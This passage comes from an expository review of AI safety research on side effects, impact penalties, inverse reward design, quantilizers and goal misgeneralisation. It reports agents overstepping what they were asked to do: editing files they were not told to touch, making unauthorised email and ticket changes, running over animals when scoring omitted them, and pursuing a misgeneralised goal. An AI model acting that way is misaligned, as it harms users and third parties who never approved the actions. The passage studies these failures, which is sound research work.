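The agent first acts at random for 100,000 steps, recording images that are used to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then tries to reconstruct it. This autoencoder compresses each image to a single number, which becomes the auxiliary reward. Nobody chose what the number should represent. Over the next million steps, a second network learns Q, the amount of auxiliary reward the agent could collect after each possible action. In the last 3.9 million steps, the agent learns its real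 task while AUP penalizes changes in Q. The penalty's weight, λ, rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent can learn the task before the penalty becomes large.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with four other agents. Two had no penalty and learned with the standard algorithms PPO and DQN. The third was penalized for every difference from the starting state. The fourth used AUP with a random projection of the image as its auxiliary reward, without an autoencoder. They trained and tested the agents on four tasks, using the same sets of eight random levels for training and testing. The table shows the results for AUP, PPO (the algorithm AUP was built on) and the starting-state penalty.

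| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with PPO | AUP's reward, compared with PPO | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill targets | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Fill targets, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Fill targets, with spawners | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |

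AUP reduced side effects least when the task was to remove red cells, preventing only a quarter of the side effects. It earned less reward than PPO only in the levels with more green cells. The starting-state penalty caused less damage than AUP in both, but these levels were static, so a penalty for any change measured almost the same thing as the side-effect score. With spawners, the agent with that penalty wandered about and usually achieved nothing. AUP's result with spawners is the most impressive, because it disturbed fewer than half as many green cells as PPO even though the world was changing by itself.

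Turner and colleagues suspect that one random goal was enough because destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve. If so, more goals should work at least as well, and in the grid worlds they had worked better. But in SafeLife, agents with four or eight goals did poorly, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The results also depended on which random levels the agent got. In a second experiment on the first task, with the same settings, the agent's side effects were just over half of PPO's instead of 28%. When the final λ was well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

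The penalty took effect only after 1.1 million steps, so it did nothing to prevent damage before then, though this hardly matters in a game. The penalty also compared single actions using learned Q-values, like the model-free version of AUP that had failed the off-switch test in the grid worlds. SafeLife had no off-switch, so that test could not be repeated there.

The 2020 agents were small neural networks that learned one game from scratch over millions of steps. A language-model agent has already finished training when it receives a task. It doesn't come with Q-values for an auxiliary goal, so an impact penalty for it has to compare something else.

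### Judges' scores and a penalty that adjusts itself

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from judges. A judge can be anything that returns a number, such as a small language model that rates how honest an action is. For each possible action a in state s,

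Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from judge i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a), where U is its own rating of how useful the action is.

Suppose an agent playing a text adventure rates lying to a guard at 9 and walking away, the baseline, at 5. Five judges score both actions, and the gaps between each judge's two scores add up to 8 points. Lying is then worth 9 − 8λ, so the agent lies if λ is below 0.5 and walks away otherwise. The judges can disagree about what the agent should do, but the lie is penalised only if some of them score it differently from the baseline. As in AUP, the penalty applies in both directions, so an action that every judge considers better than the baseline is penalised too.

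The system adjusts λ after every step:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α)

The loss is 0 if the action was acceptable and 1 if it was a violation, α is the rate of violations that the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With α = 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.95η and a safe step lowers it by 0.05η. Nineteen safe steps offset one violation, so λ stays level when one step in 20, or 5%, is a violation. If violations are more frequent, λ rises and the agent becomes more cautious.

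Overman and Bayati prove that, after n steps, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

Here λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline. The proof assumes that the baseline never causes a loss and that at least one judge distinguishes every other action from it. It assumes nothing about which situations come up or how often, so the bound still holds if the environment changes. The second term can be large at first. If λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 0.8 and η is 0.1, the bound is 14% after 100 steps and 5.09% after 10,000.

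They tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, including killing, deception and theft. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the usefulness of about five available actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted violations beyond that minimum. The calculation with 19 safe steps therefore applies to an action with one avoidable violation. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

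| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violation rates stayed close to the targets. In the first game, the agent lost almost no reward at α = 0.15, but in the second it lost at least a fifth of its reward at every setting. The experiment is better evidence for the adjustment rule than for the judges. Another copy of Sonnet had already counted the violations in every available action to find the baseline, so the system had the information to avoid all of them without any judges. Judges would be more useful where nobody has such a count.

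A guaranteed rate of violations also does not protect against a single catastrophe. A 5% rate permits five violations in 100 steps and puts no limit on how bad each one is. In the games, a killing and a broken promise each count as one violation. The system becomes cautious only after something has gone wrong. With the numbers above, λ starts at 0 and each violation adds 0.095, so the agent has to commit at least nine violations before λ reaches 0.8. The designer could start λ at 0.9, but every safe step then lowers it by 0.005, so it is back at 0.8 after 20 safe steps and keeps falling until the agent commits a violation. This is reasonable if violations are minor and frequent, but if the first one is fatal, there is no later step at which to correct the rate. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions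 separately.

### A penalty written into the instructions

A designer can also tell a language model about a penalty. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tried this with pairs of agents that had separate tasks in one code repository. One agent needed a change to a file that the other owned. It was supposed to send the request to a reviewer, but the reviewer had stopped responding. The owner could still edit the file and often did, although nobody had told it to help and it gained nothing by doing so.

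Some favours broke software belonging to other teams, who were not there to object. In one task, a service needed to handle pages of up to 1,000 items, so the owner raised a limit shared by all services from 100 to 1,000. A harmless solution was to add a separate setting for that service. Choudhury and colleagues count a favour as harmful if it makes an absent team's tests fail and undoing it makes them pass again.

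They measured the effect of a penalty on one model, GPT-6 Luna, in 20 runs of 10 tasks. In every task the obvious change was harmful and a harmless alternative existed. The agents normally earned 10 points for each of their own tests that passed. In the penalty condition, the instructions said the agents would also lose 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed, and the agents saw a running record of their losses. Two other conditions had no penalty but gave the agents a report on the previous task. "Raw" feedback listed the failed tests and the files responsible. "Causal" feedback also identified the exact change that had caused each failure. The last two columns of the table convert the percentages into numbers of favours over the 200 tasks.

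| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours | Harmless favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours but also reduced favours overall. The requesting agent succeeded in 70.5% of tasks, down from 77.5% without the penalty. Some of the lost favours would have been harmless. In one task, an owner without the penalty safely extended how long a single service kept its logs. With the penalty, the owner said it had no objection to the same change but didn't make it, and the other agent kept asking the absent reviewer. In other tasks, the penalty led the agents to a better solution, which is why the number of harmless favours rose.

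Causal feedback led to about as many harmful favours as the penalty did but many more harmless ones, and the requesting agent succeeded in 83.5% of tasks. An agent that knows which line broke another team's software can choose a different line next time, whereas losing points also gives it a reason not to help. The difference between 34 and 36 harmful favours is too small to be meaningful, and the experiment tested only one model. In the main experiment, which had no penalty, at most 1.4% of the favours that Claude Sonnet 5.5 did on such tasks were harmful.

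Both remedies depended on existing tests for the absent teams' software. This makes the penalty narrower than AUP's, since it applies only to harm that somebody has written a test for. The tests also detected damage only after it happened. The repository was reset before each new task, so the agents could learn from breaking things without lasting damage, which they couldn't do in a live system. A working reviewer was more effective than either remedy. In a separate comparison over 100 tasks, Choudhury and colleagues found that favours disappeared when the reviewer was always available, and the requesting agent's success rate rose from 54% to 93%.

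### How much of the world the penalty has to see

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) argues that impact measures need observable states and therefore apply only to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds. An agent on the open internet sees only a tiny part of what it affects, and nobody can say in advance which features of the world to watch for signs of a global catastrophe.

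Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, make a similar case method by method, though without experiments. Relative reachability averages over every state in the environment, so it needs a complete list of states. The future-tasks method has to simulate, from the start, a world in which the agent did nothing, and errors in that simulation accumulate. Schimpf and Fluri are less critical of AUP, which should work wherever an agent can learn to estimate future reward, something that doesn't require observing the whole environment.

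SafeLife doesn't settle whether they are right about AUP. The agent saw a window of 25 by 25 squares around itself, and the levels in Wainwright and Eckersley's benchmark measure 26 by 26, so the window leaves very little of a level out of view. Turner and colleagues say they had not tested partly hidden environments.

The method with judges doesn't need a full state, since a judge can score an action from a few paragraphs of text. But somebody still has to observe the loss. Overman and Bayati show that a limited delay in reporting it makes little difference in the long run. Violations that nobody ever notices are a bigger problem, because the system records them as safe steps and lowers λ. If people notice only half of the violations of each kind, a target of 5% allows a true rate of up to 10%.

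In office software, an evaluator can measure many side effects without observing the whole world. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program compares this list with a log of the agent's changes. If a user asks for a reply to a customer and the agent also comments on a related internal ticket, the comment is a side effect. Across 11 language models, 15.2% of runs had at least one unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, for which the agent was supposed to ask a question before changing anything. Without those tasks, 4.1% of successful runs had an unauthorised change.

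The same benchmark can measure whether a remedy works. In a test on 115 tasks, instructing the agent to ask for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% in three models, but lowered the share of goals achieved by 13–17 percentage points. A log of an agent's actions is enough to measure some side effects, so Osogami's objection is too broad if it means that nobody can measure side effects outside a grid world.

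However, the log works because people wrote down what was allowed in every task, and an impact penalty was supposed to spare them that work. The log also records whether a change was authorised, but not whether it did harm. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects visible outside the organisation, such as an email to the wrong customer. The log shows that the agent sent the email but not what the customer did next, so the objection still applies to consequences of that kind.

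Osogami instead proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Regulators would allow sequences of T actions only after good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are very safe. Counting actions requires no knowledge of the state of the world, but the proposal assumes that designers have already excluded any single action that is dangerous in normal circumstances. It is also aimed at extinction and global catastrophe, and a limit on length is a weak safeguard against everyday damage such as misdirected emails. Every run in the office benchmark had at most 16 steps, and a single unauthorised email counted as a side effect.

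## Treating the written goal as incomplete evidence: the unexpected lava

An impact penalty keeps the written reward function and adds a penalty for changing the environment. Other researchers question the reward function itself. Designers write a reward function with certain situations in mind and check that it leads to good behaviour in them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent should therefore treat the reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it.

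In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and keeps the robot off the grass. Later the robot comes to a field of lava. The reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximises that function may drive in. But adding a heavy penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour in any of the places Alice had in mind, so its absence doesn't show that she considers lava harmless.

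### What the robot can infer from the reward

Inverse reward design turns this argument into a calculation. Each route has a list of features φ, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the reward for a route is the weighted sum w·φ. Alice wrote the weights w̃, called the proxy. The robot works out φ̃, the average features of the routes it would take in Alice's training environment if it followed her proxy. The probability that her true weights are w is then

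P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The prior P(w) is how plausible the weights were before the robot saw what Alice wrote. The exponential is large if her proxy leads to behaviour in training that earns a high reward under w. The number β is how competent a designer the robot assumes Alice to be. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy she could have written, so dividing by it compares her choice with the alternatives. Without Z(w), weights that give every route a high reward would look probable whatever Alice wrote.

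Suppose the training yard has two routes, one over 8 squares of dirt and one over 4 squares of grass. Alice could have written a proxy for either, and she chose the dirt route. Each square of dirt carries a penalty of 1, and the robot is uncertain whether the penalty for each square of grass is 3 or 1. The dirt route scores −8 in both cases, so the exponential is the same and only Z(w) differs. The grass route scores −12 if the grass penalty is 3 and −4 if it is 1. With β = 1, the probability that Alice would choose the dirt route is e⁻⁸/(e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹²), or 98%, if the grass penalty is 3, and e⁻⁸/(e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁴), or 2%, if it is 1. If the robot considered both penalties equally likely beforehand, it now assigns a 98% probability to a grass penalty of 3. With β = 0.1, which describes a much more careless designer, it assigns only 60%.

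The robot learns nothing about lava because neither training route crosses any. The weight on lava is multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula, so the probabilities for that weight stay as they were in the prior. This result depends on the robot knowing which environment Alice had in mind. If it wrongly believed that her dirt route included a square of lava, it would conclude that she didn't mind lava much. The candidates for the true reward must also include some that she didn't think of. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows for this by keeping the set of possible true rewards separate from the set of proxies.

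### Why the average is not enough

Suppose a square of lava is worth −10, 0 or +10, each with probability one third. The robot can take a shortcut over 3 squares of dirt and 1 of lava, or a longer route over 8 squares of dirt.

| Value of lava | Shortcut | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −8 |
| 0 | −3 | −8 |
| +10 | +7 | −8 |
| Average | −3 | −8 |
| Worst case | −13 | −8 |

A robot that maximises its average reward over the possible reward functions takes the shortcut through the lava. Averaging gives the same plan as using a single reward function with the average weights, and here the average weight on lava is 0, just as in Alice's proxy, so the robot's uncertainty has no effect on what it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample possible weights and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample, which leads it to go round the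 lava.

Worst-case planning can still send the robot through lava if the detour is long enough. If the way round took 14 squares, the shortcut's worst case of −13 would be better and the robot would drive through. If the prior included a value of −1,000, the robot would accept a detour of almost any length. Whoever chooses the prior therefore decides how long a detour the robot will take to avoid unfamiliar things.

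The designer also has to choose a reference point. An action whose features are all zero scores 0 under every set of weights, so a worst-case planner prefers it to any action that might score below 0. The zero point is often an accident of how the features were encoded. Setting it at the robot's starting position makes a very uncertain robot stay put. Setting it at the average features seen in training makes the robot look for routes like those it would have taken in training. The second choice worked best in the experiments, probably because the test maps resembled the training map. Choosing the baseline for an impact penalty raises much the same difficulty.

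The experiments took place in Lavaland, a grid world whose training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass and whose test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate sensor reading for each terrain, including lava. In a harder version, it saw 50 numbers for each square, and Alice fitted her proxy to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, so the proxy gave lava an arbitrary value. In both versions, inverse reward design with worst-case planning kept the robot out of the lava far better than following the proxy literally. It did less well when the proxy used a classifier that sorted every square into a familiar type. Such a classifier can label lava as the target, which hides that the terrain is new.

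The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. In the shortcut example, a robot that goes around the lava loses 15 points if lava turns out to be worth +10. Such losses would add up in a changing environment, where a cleaning robot might avoid every new rug. The method also requires the robot to solve planning problems while it makes its inferences, and it assumes that some weighted sum of the features comes close to what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that further progress would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

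### Reading the state of a room

People also leave evidence of what they want in the places where they live. In an example from AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021), someone who comes across an elaborate house of cards will take care not to knock it down, even if they have never seen one before, because somebody evidently put a lot of effort into it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, apply this reasoning to a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Their Alice forgot to mention the vase, but she has been walking about the room and the vase is still whole. Suppose she crossed the room five times and half of the convenient routes would have broken it. If she didn't care, the chance of finding the vase whole would be 1/2⁵, or about 3%. If she always avoided it, the chance would be 100%. A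 robot that initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should now be 97% sure that she cares. A carpet would look much the same whether or not she liked walking on it, so its condition is little evidence of her preference.

The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers every way Alice could have acted over the previous T time steps to produce the present state. It assumes she usually picks the better action when one is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random when they are about equally good. It then finds the reward weights that make the present state most probable. The robot maximises a combination of the reward defined by these weights and the reward function Alice wrote.

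Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm against the written reward alone and against two impact penalties. The table shows which robots did what Alice wanted.

| Environment | Written reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Moving toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Apples to pick | no | no | no | yes |
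| Train that needs a battery | no | no | no | yes |
| Vase Alice never went near | no | yes | yes | no |

The penalty for any change made the robot break the toy train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. The battery test shows the algorithm's main advantage over impact penalties. Alice told the robot only to go to a door, but the room contained a train that would stop without a new battery. The room had earlier held two batteries and now held one, and the train was running, so the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted it to run. The robot then put in the remaining battery. Both penalties counted using the battery as damage.

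The last row shows the weakness of relying on traces. Alice's route never came close to the vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot walked through it. Uncertainty about where Alice had started made the robot safer, because it then considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and so avoided it.

The method also needs a good estimate of how long Alice has been at work. Two apples in a basket after a few steps suggest she wants apples, but the same two after 100 steps suggest she hardly cares. Overestimating this time is less harmful when inferring what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that she wants it intact. Some preferences leave no trace of human effort. For example, people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it.

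All these robots had a perfect model of how their room worked and a hand-written list of its relevant features. A later paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, notes that simulating every possible past is feasible only in grid worlds, and adds learned features to handle more complex tasks. Even then, the state of a room reflects what people wanted in the past, which can mislead a robot if, for example, a new tenant wants the carefully built house of cards gone.

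### Learning from complaints

A robot can also learn about side effects while it works, from people's reactions. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. They trust the reward function for the task itself and leave it unchanged, since changing it in a system already in use would require extensive new tests. The robot learns a separate penalty for side effects and tries to reduce that penalty without falling too far short on its task.

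The permitted shortfall is called the slack. In the driving test, a car gets a penalty of 1 per square at high speed and 2 at low speed, and it splashes water if it drives fast through a puddle. Suppose the route has 20 squares, 3 of them with puddles. The total penalty is 20 if the car drives fast throughout and 23 if it slows down for the puddles, so it needs a slack of 3 to avoid all the splashes. Once the side effects are known, an algorithm can find the minimum slack by planning the task twice, the second time without any action that causes a side effect. If the safe plan takes ten times as long, the owner may prefer to accept a side effect such as a dirty rug.

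The robot can gather feedback by asking a person to approve or reject particular actions, letting the person stop it and show it a better action, or comparing its plan with a demonstration. It can also explore, preferably in a simulator. A statistical model then extends the feedback to situations where the robot received none.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested these methods on 15-by-15 grids, with penalties of 5 for mild side effects and 10 for severe ones. A software oracle stood in for the person. Corrections needed the fewest examples, because each one identified a good action as well as a bad one. Strict approval, which rejected every action with a side effect, greatly reduced the damage after 500 queries. It did worse when some damage was unavoidable, because it rejected mild and severe side effects alike. Demonstrations were less reliable even in large numbers, since they contained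 no information about places the demonstrator never visited.

These methods failed to prevent much of the damage when the robot's description of the world lacked the relevant feature. The researchers removed floor type from the box-pushing robot's data, leaving only whether it was pushing the box. The robot then received approval for pushing on bare floor and a rejection for pushing on the rug, but couldn't tell the two situations apart. More feedback would only have repeated the contradiction. Even a robot that can detect rugs can't avoid them if they cover the whole floor, so Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that a person could roll one up.

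The method applies only to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic and that appear immediately. A person can correct a robot after it dirties a rug, but once it has driven into lava, correction comes too late.

### Pursuing a doubtful goal less hard

The methods so far try to find what the written goal omits. *Mild optimisation* instead limits how hard the agent pursues the goal, because the goal may be wrong. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe it as pursuing a goal "without trying too hard". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Jessica Taylor's work on the idea, illustrates the risk with an agent that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

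Taylor's proposal is the quantilizer. *When to use quantilization* defines it as an agent that ranks ordinary actions by their score and picks one at random from the best fraction q. "Ordinary" refers to a base distribution D, such as the actions that people usually take in the same situation. The quantilizer drops the lower-scoring actions and shares out their probability among the rest in proportion, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm done by action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it, then

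Σₐ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ D(a) c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary level.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common trading plans. One earns the most money but crashes the market, at a cost of 1 million, and the others do no harm. The expected harm from a random plan is 1,000. An agent that maximises profit always picks the plan that crashes the market, so its expected harm is 1 million. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer picks one of the 100 most profitable plans at random. It causes a crash 1% of the time, so its expected harm is 10,000, ten times that of a random plan.

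The bound holds without anyone knowing which plan is harmful or why, but it assumes that ordinary actions are safe enough. If people cause a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, the quantilizer may cause one in every 1,000. This assumption fails in the lava example. If D comes from people driving across lawns and dirt, driving straight ahead is an ordinary action, but it is disastrous in a field of lava, so limiting the agent to ten times the ordinary harm doesn't make it safe there. The harm must also never be negative, so that a benefit from one action can't cancel damage from another.

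The bound applies to one choice or one complete plan. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row and the agent quantilizes each separately. With q = 0.1, each action can become ten times as likely, so the sequence can become 1,000 times as likely. Sampling whole plans avoids this, but requires knowing how often people carry out each whole plan.

Taylor proved that no other agent earns a higher expected score while staying within the same bound for every possible kind of harm. The bound also limits what the agent can achieve. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does about as well as drawing ten ordinary actions and taking the best, which also keeps each action within ten times its usual probability. It will rarely find a plan that people think of once in a million attempts. To find one regularly, q would have to be around one in a million, and the bound would then permit a million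 times the ordinary harm.

A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. A language model trained only to predict human text is one possible base distribution, but it works only to the extent that its predictions match what careful people would do.

### Agents that already know what people value

Alice's robot had no information about what lava was. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about lava, vases and what people think of someone who breaks a vase. It could in principle fill the gaps in a goal without any of the inference methods above, if it applies what it learned from that text even when the goal doesn't mention these things.

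*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine language models that each directed two tractors in a corn-harvesting game. When an animal stood in the way, the autopilot driving the tractor stopped and had the model choose whether to drive over the animal for no extra fuel, swerve for usually 2 units, or leave the pasture for more. The models' goals never mentioned animals, but the prompt for each choice named the animal and stated how much fuel it would take to avoid it. The tractors had enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything.

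In one version of the instructions, the team's score depended on the harvest and teamwork. A second version added morality as a criterion without defining it. The table shows how often each model kept driving when it met an obstacle.

| Model | Animals, no moral criterion | Animals, moral criterion | Hay bales, moral criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 0.4% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.6% | 0.9% | 1% |
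| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100.0% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 4.5% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.0% | 5.4% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 92.2% | 88.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99% |

With the moral criterion, the ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8% of the animals, but a fault in its other run makes the two results hard to compare. All nine models avoided nearly all the rocks that would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls and the prices.

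Missing knowledge doesn't explain these results. When the moral criterion was included, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig was a living creature and that avoiding it was worth 2 units of fuel. Without the criterion, at the same point in the game, it called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". Most of the models treated the list of scored criteria much as a literal robot treats Alice's proxy, and assumed that anything left out was allowed. When Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, both drove over fewer than 1% of the animals.

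The moral criterion was also easy to weaken. The instructions included four points about controlling the tractor, none of which mentioned animals. Removing this section lowered Gemini's rate from 39% to about 4% and Sonnet's from 18% to about 3%. A neutral passage of the same length, put in its place, had almost no effect on Gemini, so the length of the instructions was not the cause. Switching off step-by-step reasoning raised Haiku's rate from 4.5% to 94.3%, even with the moral criterion in place.

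The amount of fuel needed to swerve had a smaller effect than wording. Sonnet hit 17% of the animals when swerving required 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it required 8. Several models hit some animals even when swerving required no fuel. Every model spared farm animals more often than wild ones, which Brazilek and colleagues think suggests that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property.

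A game with corn and tractors is weak evidence about what the same models would do on a real farm. The instructions asked them to treat the shift as real, but in some of their reasoning they called it a game or a simulation. They may also have read the phrase "no cost" as permission. The autopilot made the test easier by stopping to point out each animal, whereas an agent in ordinary use would have to notice most of its side effects without a prompt. The autopilot didn't stop to ask about the neighbour's corn, and every model took some. The moral criterion made no significant difference to how much they took.

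### Asking what the goal means

The tractor drivers couldn't ask the farmer whether the animals mattered. One question would have settled that, and one would also settle the value of lava. If Alice's robot asks before choosing a route, it goes round when lava is worth −10, scoring −8, and otherwise takes the shortcut, scoring −3 or +7. Its average score is then about −1.3, compared with −3 for taking the shortcut without asking. A robot that maximises its average score should therefore ask if asking lowers the score by less than about 1.7 points.

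A strict worst-case planner would never ask about the lava. Going round guarantees it −8. If it loses 1 point by asking, learns that lava is worth −10, and then goes round, it ends up with −9, so asking makes its worst case worse. A cautious robot may therefore have no reason to ask for help. The designer has to give it one, for example by letting it compare average outcomes when deciding whether to ask and worst cases when deciding where to drive.

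Taylor and colleagues describe the problem of recognising when to ask, and asking only when necessary. They retell a parable about a neural network that learned to distinguish American tanks from Soviet ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all those of American tanks from cloudy days, so the network learned to measure brightness. A better learner would consider both explanations and ask about a picture that separates them, such as an American tank in sunshine. It can do this only if it considers brightness as a possible explanation, just as Alice's robot can ask about lava only if it notices that the ground is unfamiliar.

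Language models can ask such questions in plain language. Asking for confirmation prevented many unauthorised changes in the office benchmark described earlier, but the researchers had told the models to ask. A model that treats an omission as permission, as most did on the farm, has no reason to ask. Asking before a potentially dangerous action is a separate problem, because the agent may understand its goal perfectly and still not know what the action will do.

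A changing environment can also make an old answer wrong. Taylor and colleagues point out that most methods for choosing questions assume either a very simple set of explanations or new cases that resemble the training data. They imagine the Soviets learning about the tank detector and disguising their tanks to look American. Spammers already do something similar when they rewrite messages to get past a filter.

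## A learned goal that fails when the environment changes: the moved coin

Alice's reward function for the driving robot omitted lava. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward function that omits nothing, if two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training. Nobody notices the mistake until the environment changes and the two goals lead to different actions.

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in the style of Sonic. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a test of how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

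### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

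The agent sometimes picks up the moved coin because the coin happens to lie on its route. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment, in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and it continued to the right after passing it.

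Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often. Larger shares reduced these failures further.

The same researchers tested a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent picks up keys and uses one for each chest it opens, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In a maze with ten keys and five chests, the agent needed only five keys, but it routinely went out of its way to collect all ten before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

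### Losing a skill or misusing it

An agent in a new environment may also lose its skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one agent that showed both kinds of failure. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot through a 3D world full of obstacles. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses.

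Standing still or moving at random in that world usually earns 0 or 1 point, so the agent that kept its skill did worse than one with no skill. A competent agent can reach bad outcomes that an incompetent one is unlikely to cause by accident. Suppose a cleaning robot was trained to empty a bin that always stood beside the desk. If it loses its bearings in a new office, it bumps into a wall and somebody comes to help. If it still navigates well but has learned to empty whatever stands beside the desk, it may carry a box of contracts to the shredder. Loss of skill is not always the milder failure, though, since a helicopter that can no longer fly will crash.

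### Why the reward cannot separate the two goals

A learning algorithm changes the policy only in response to the rewards the policy earns. In every training level, seeking the coin and running to the wall lead to the same place and earn the same 10 points, so the rewards don't show which goal the agent is learning. The reward function would correctly give 0 to an agent that missed a moved coin, but the coin is never moved in training.

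The outcome then depends on which pattern the agent's neural network picks up most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect this to be a goal that relies on simpler features or brings more frequent feedback than the intended one. Running right, for example, doesn't require the network to recognise a coin. In another of their tests, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

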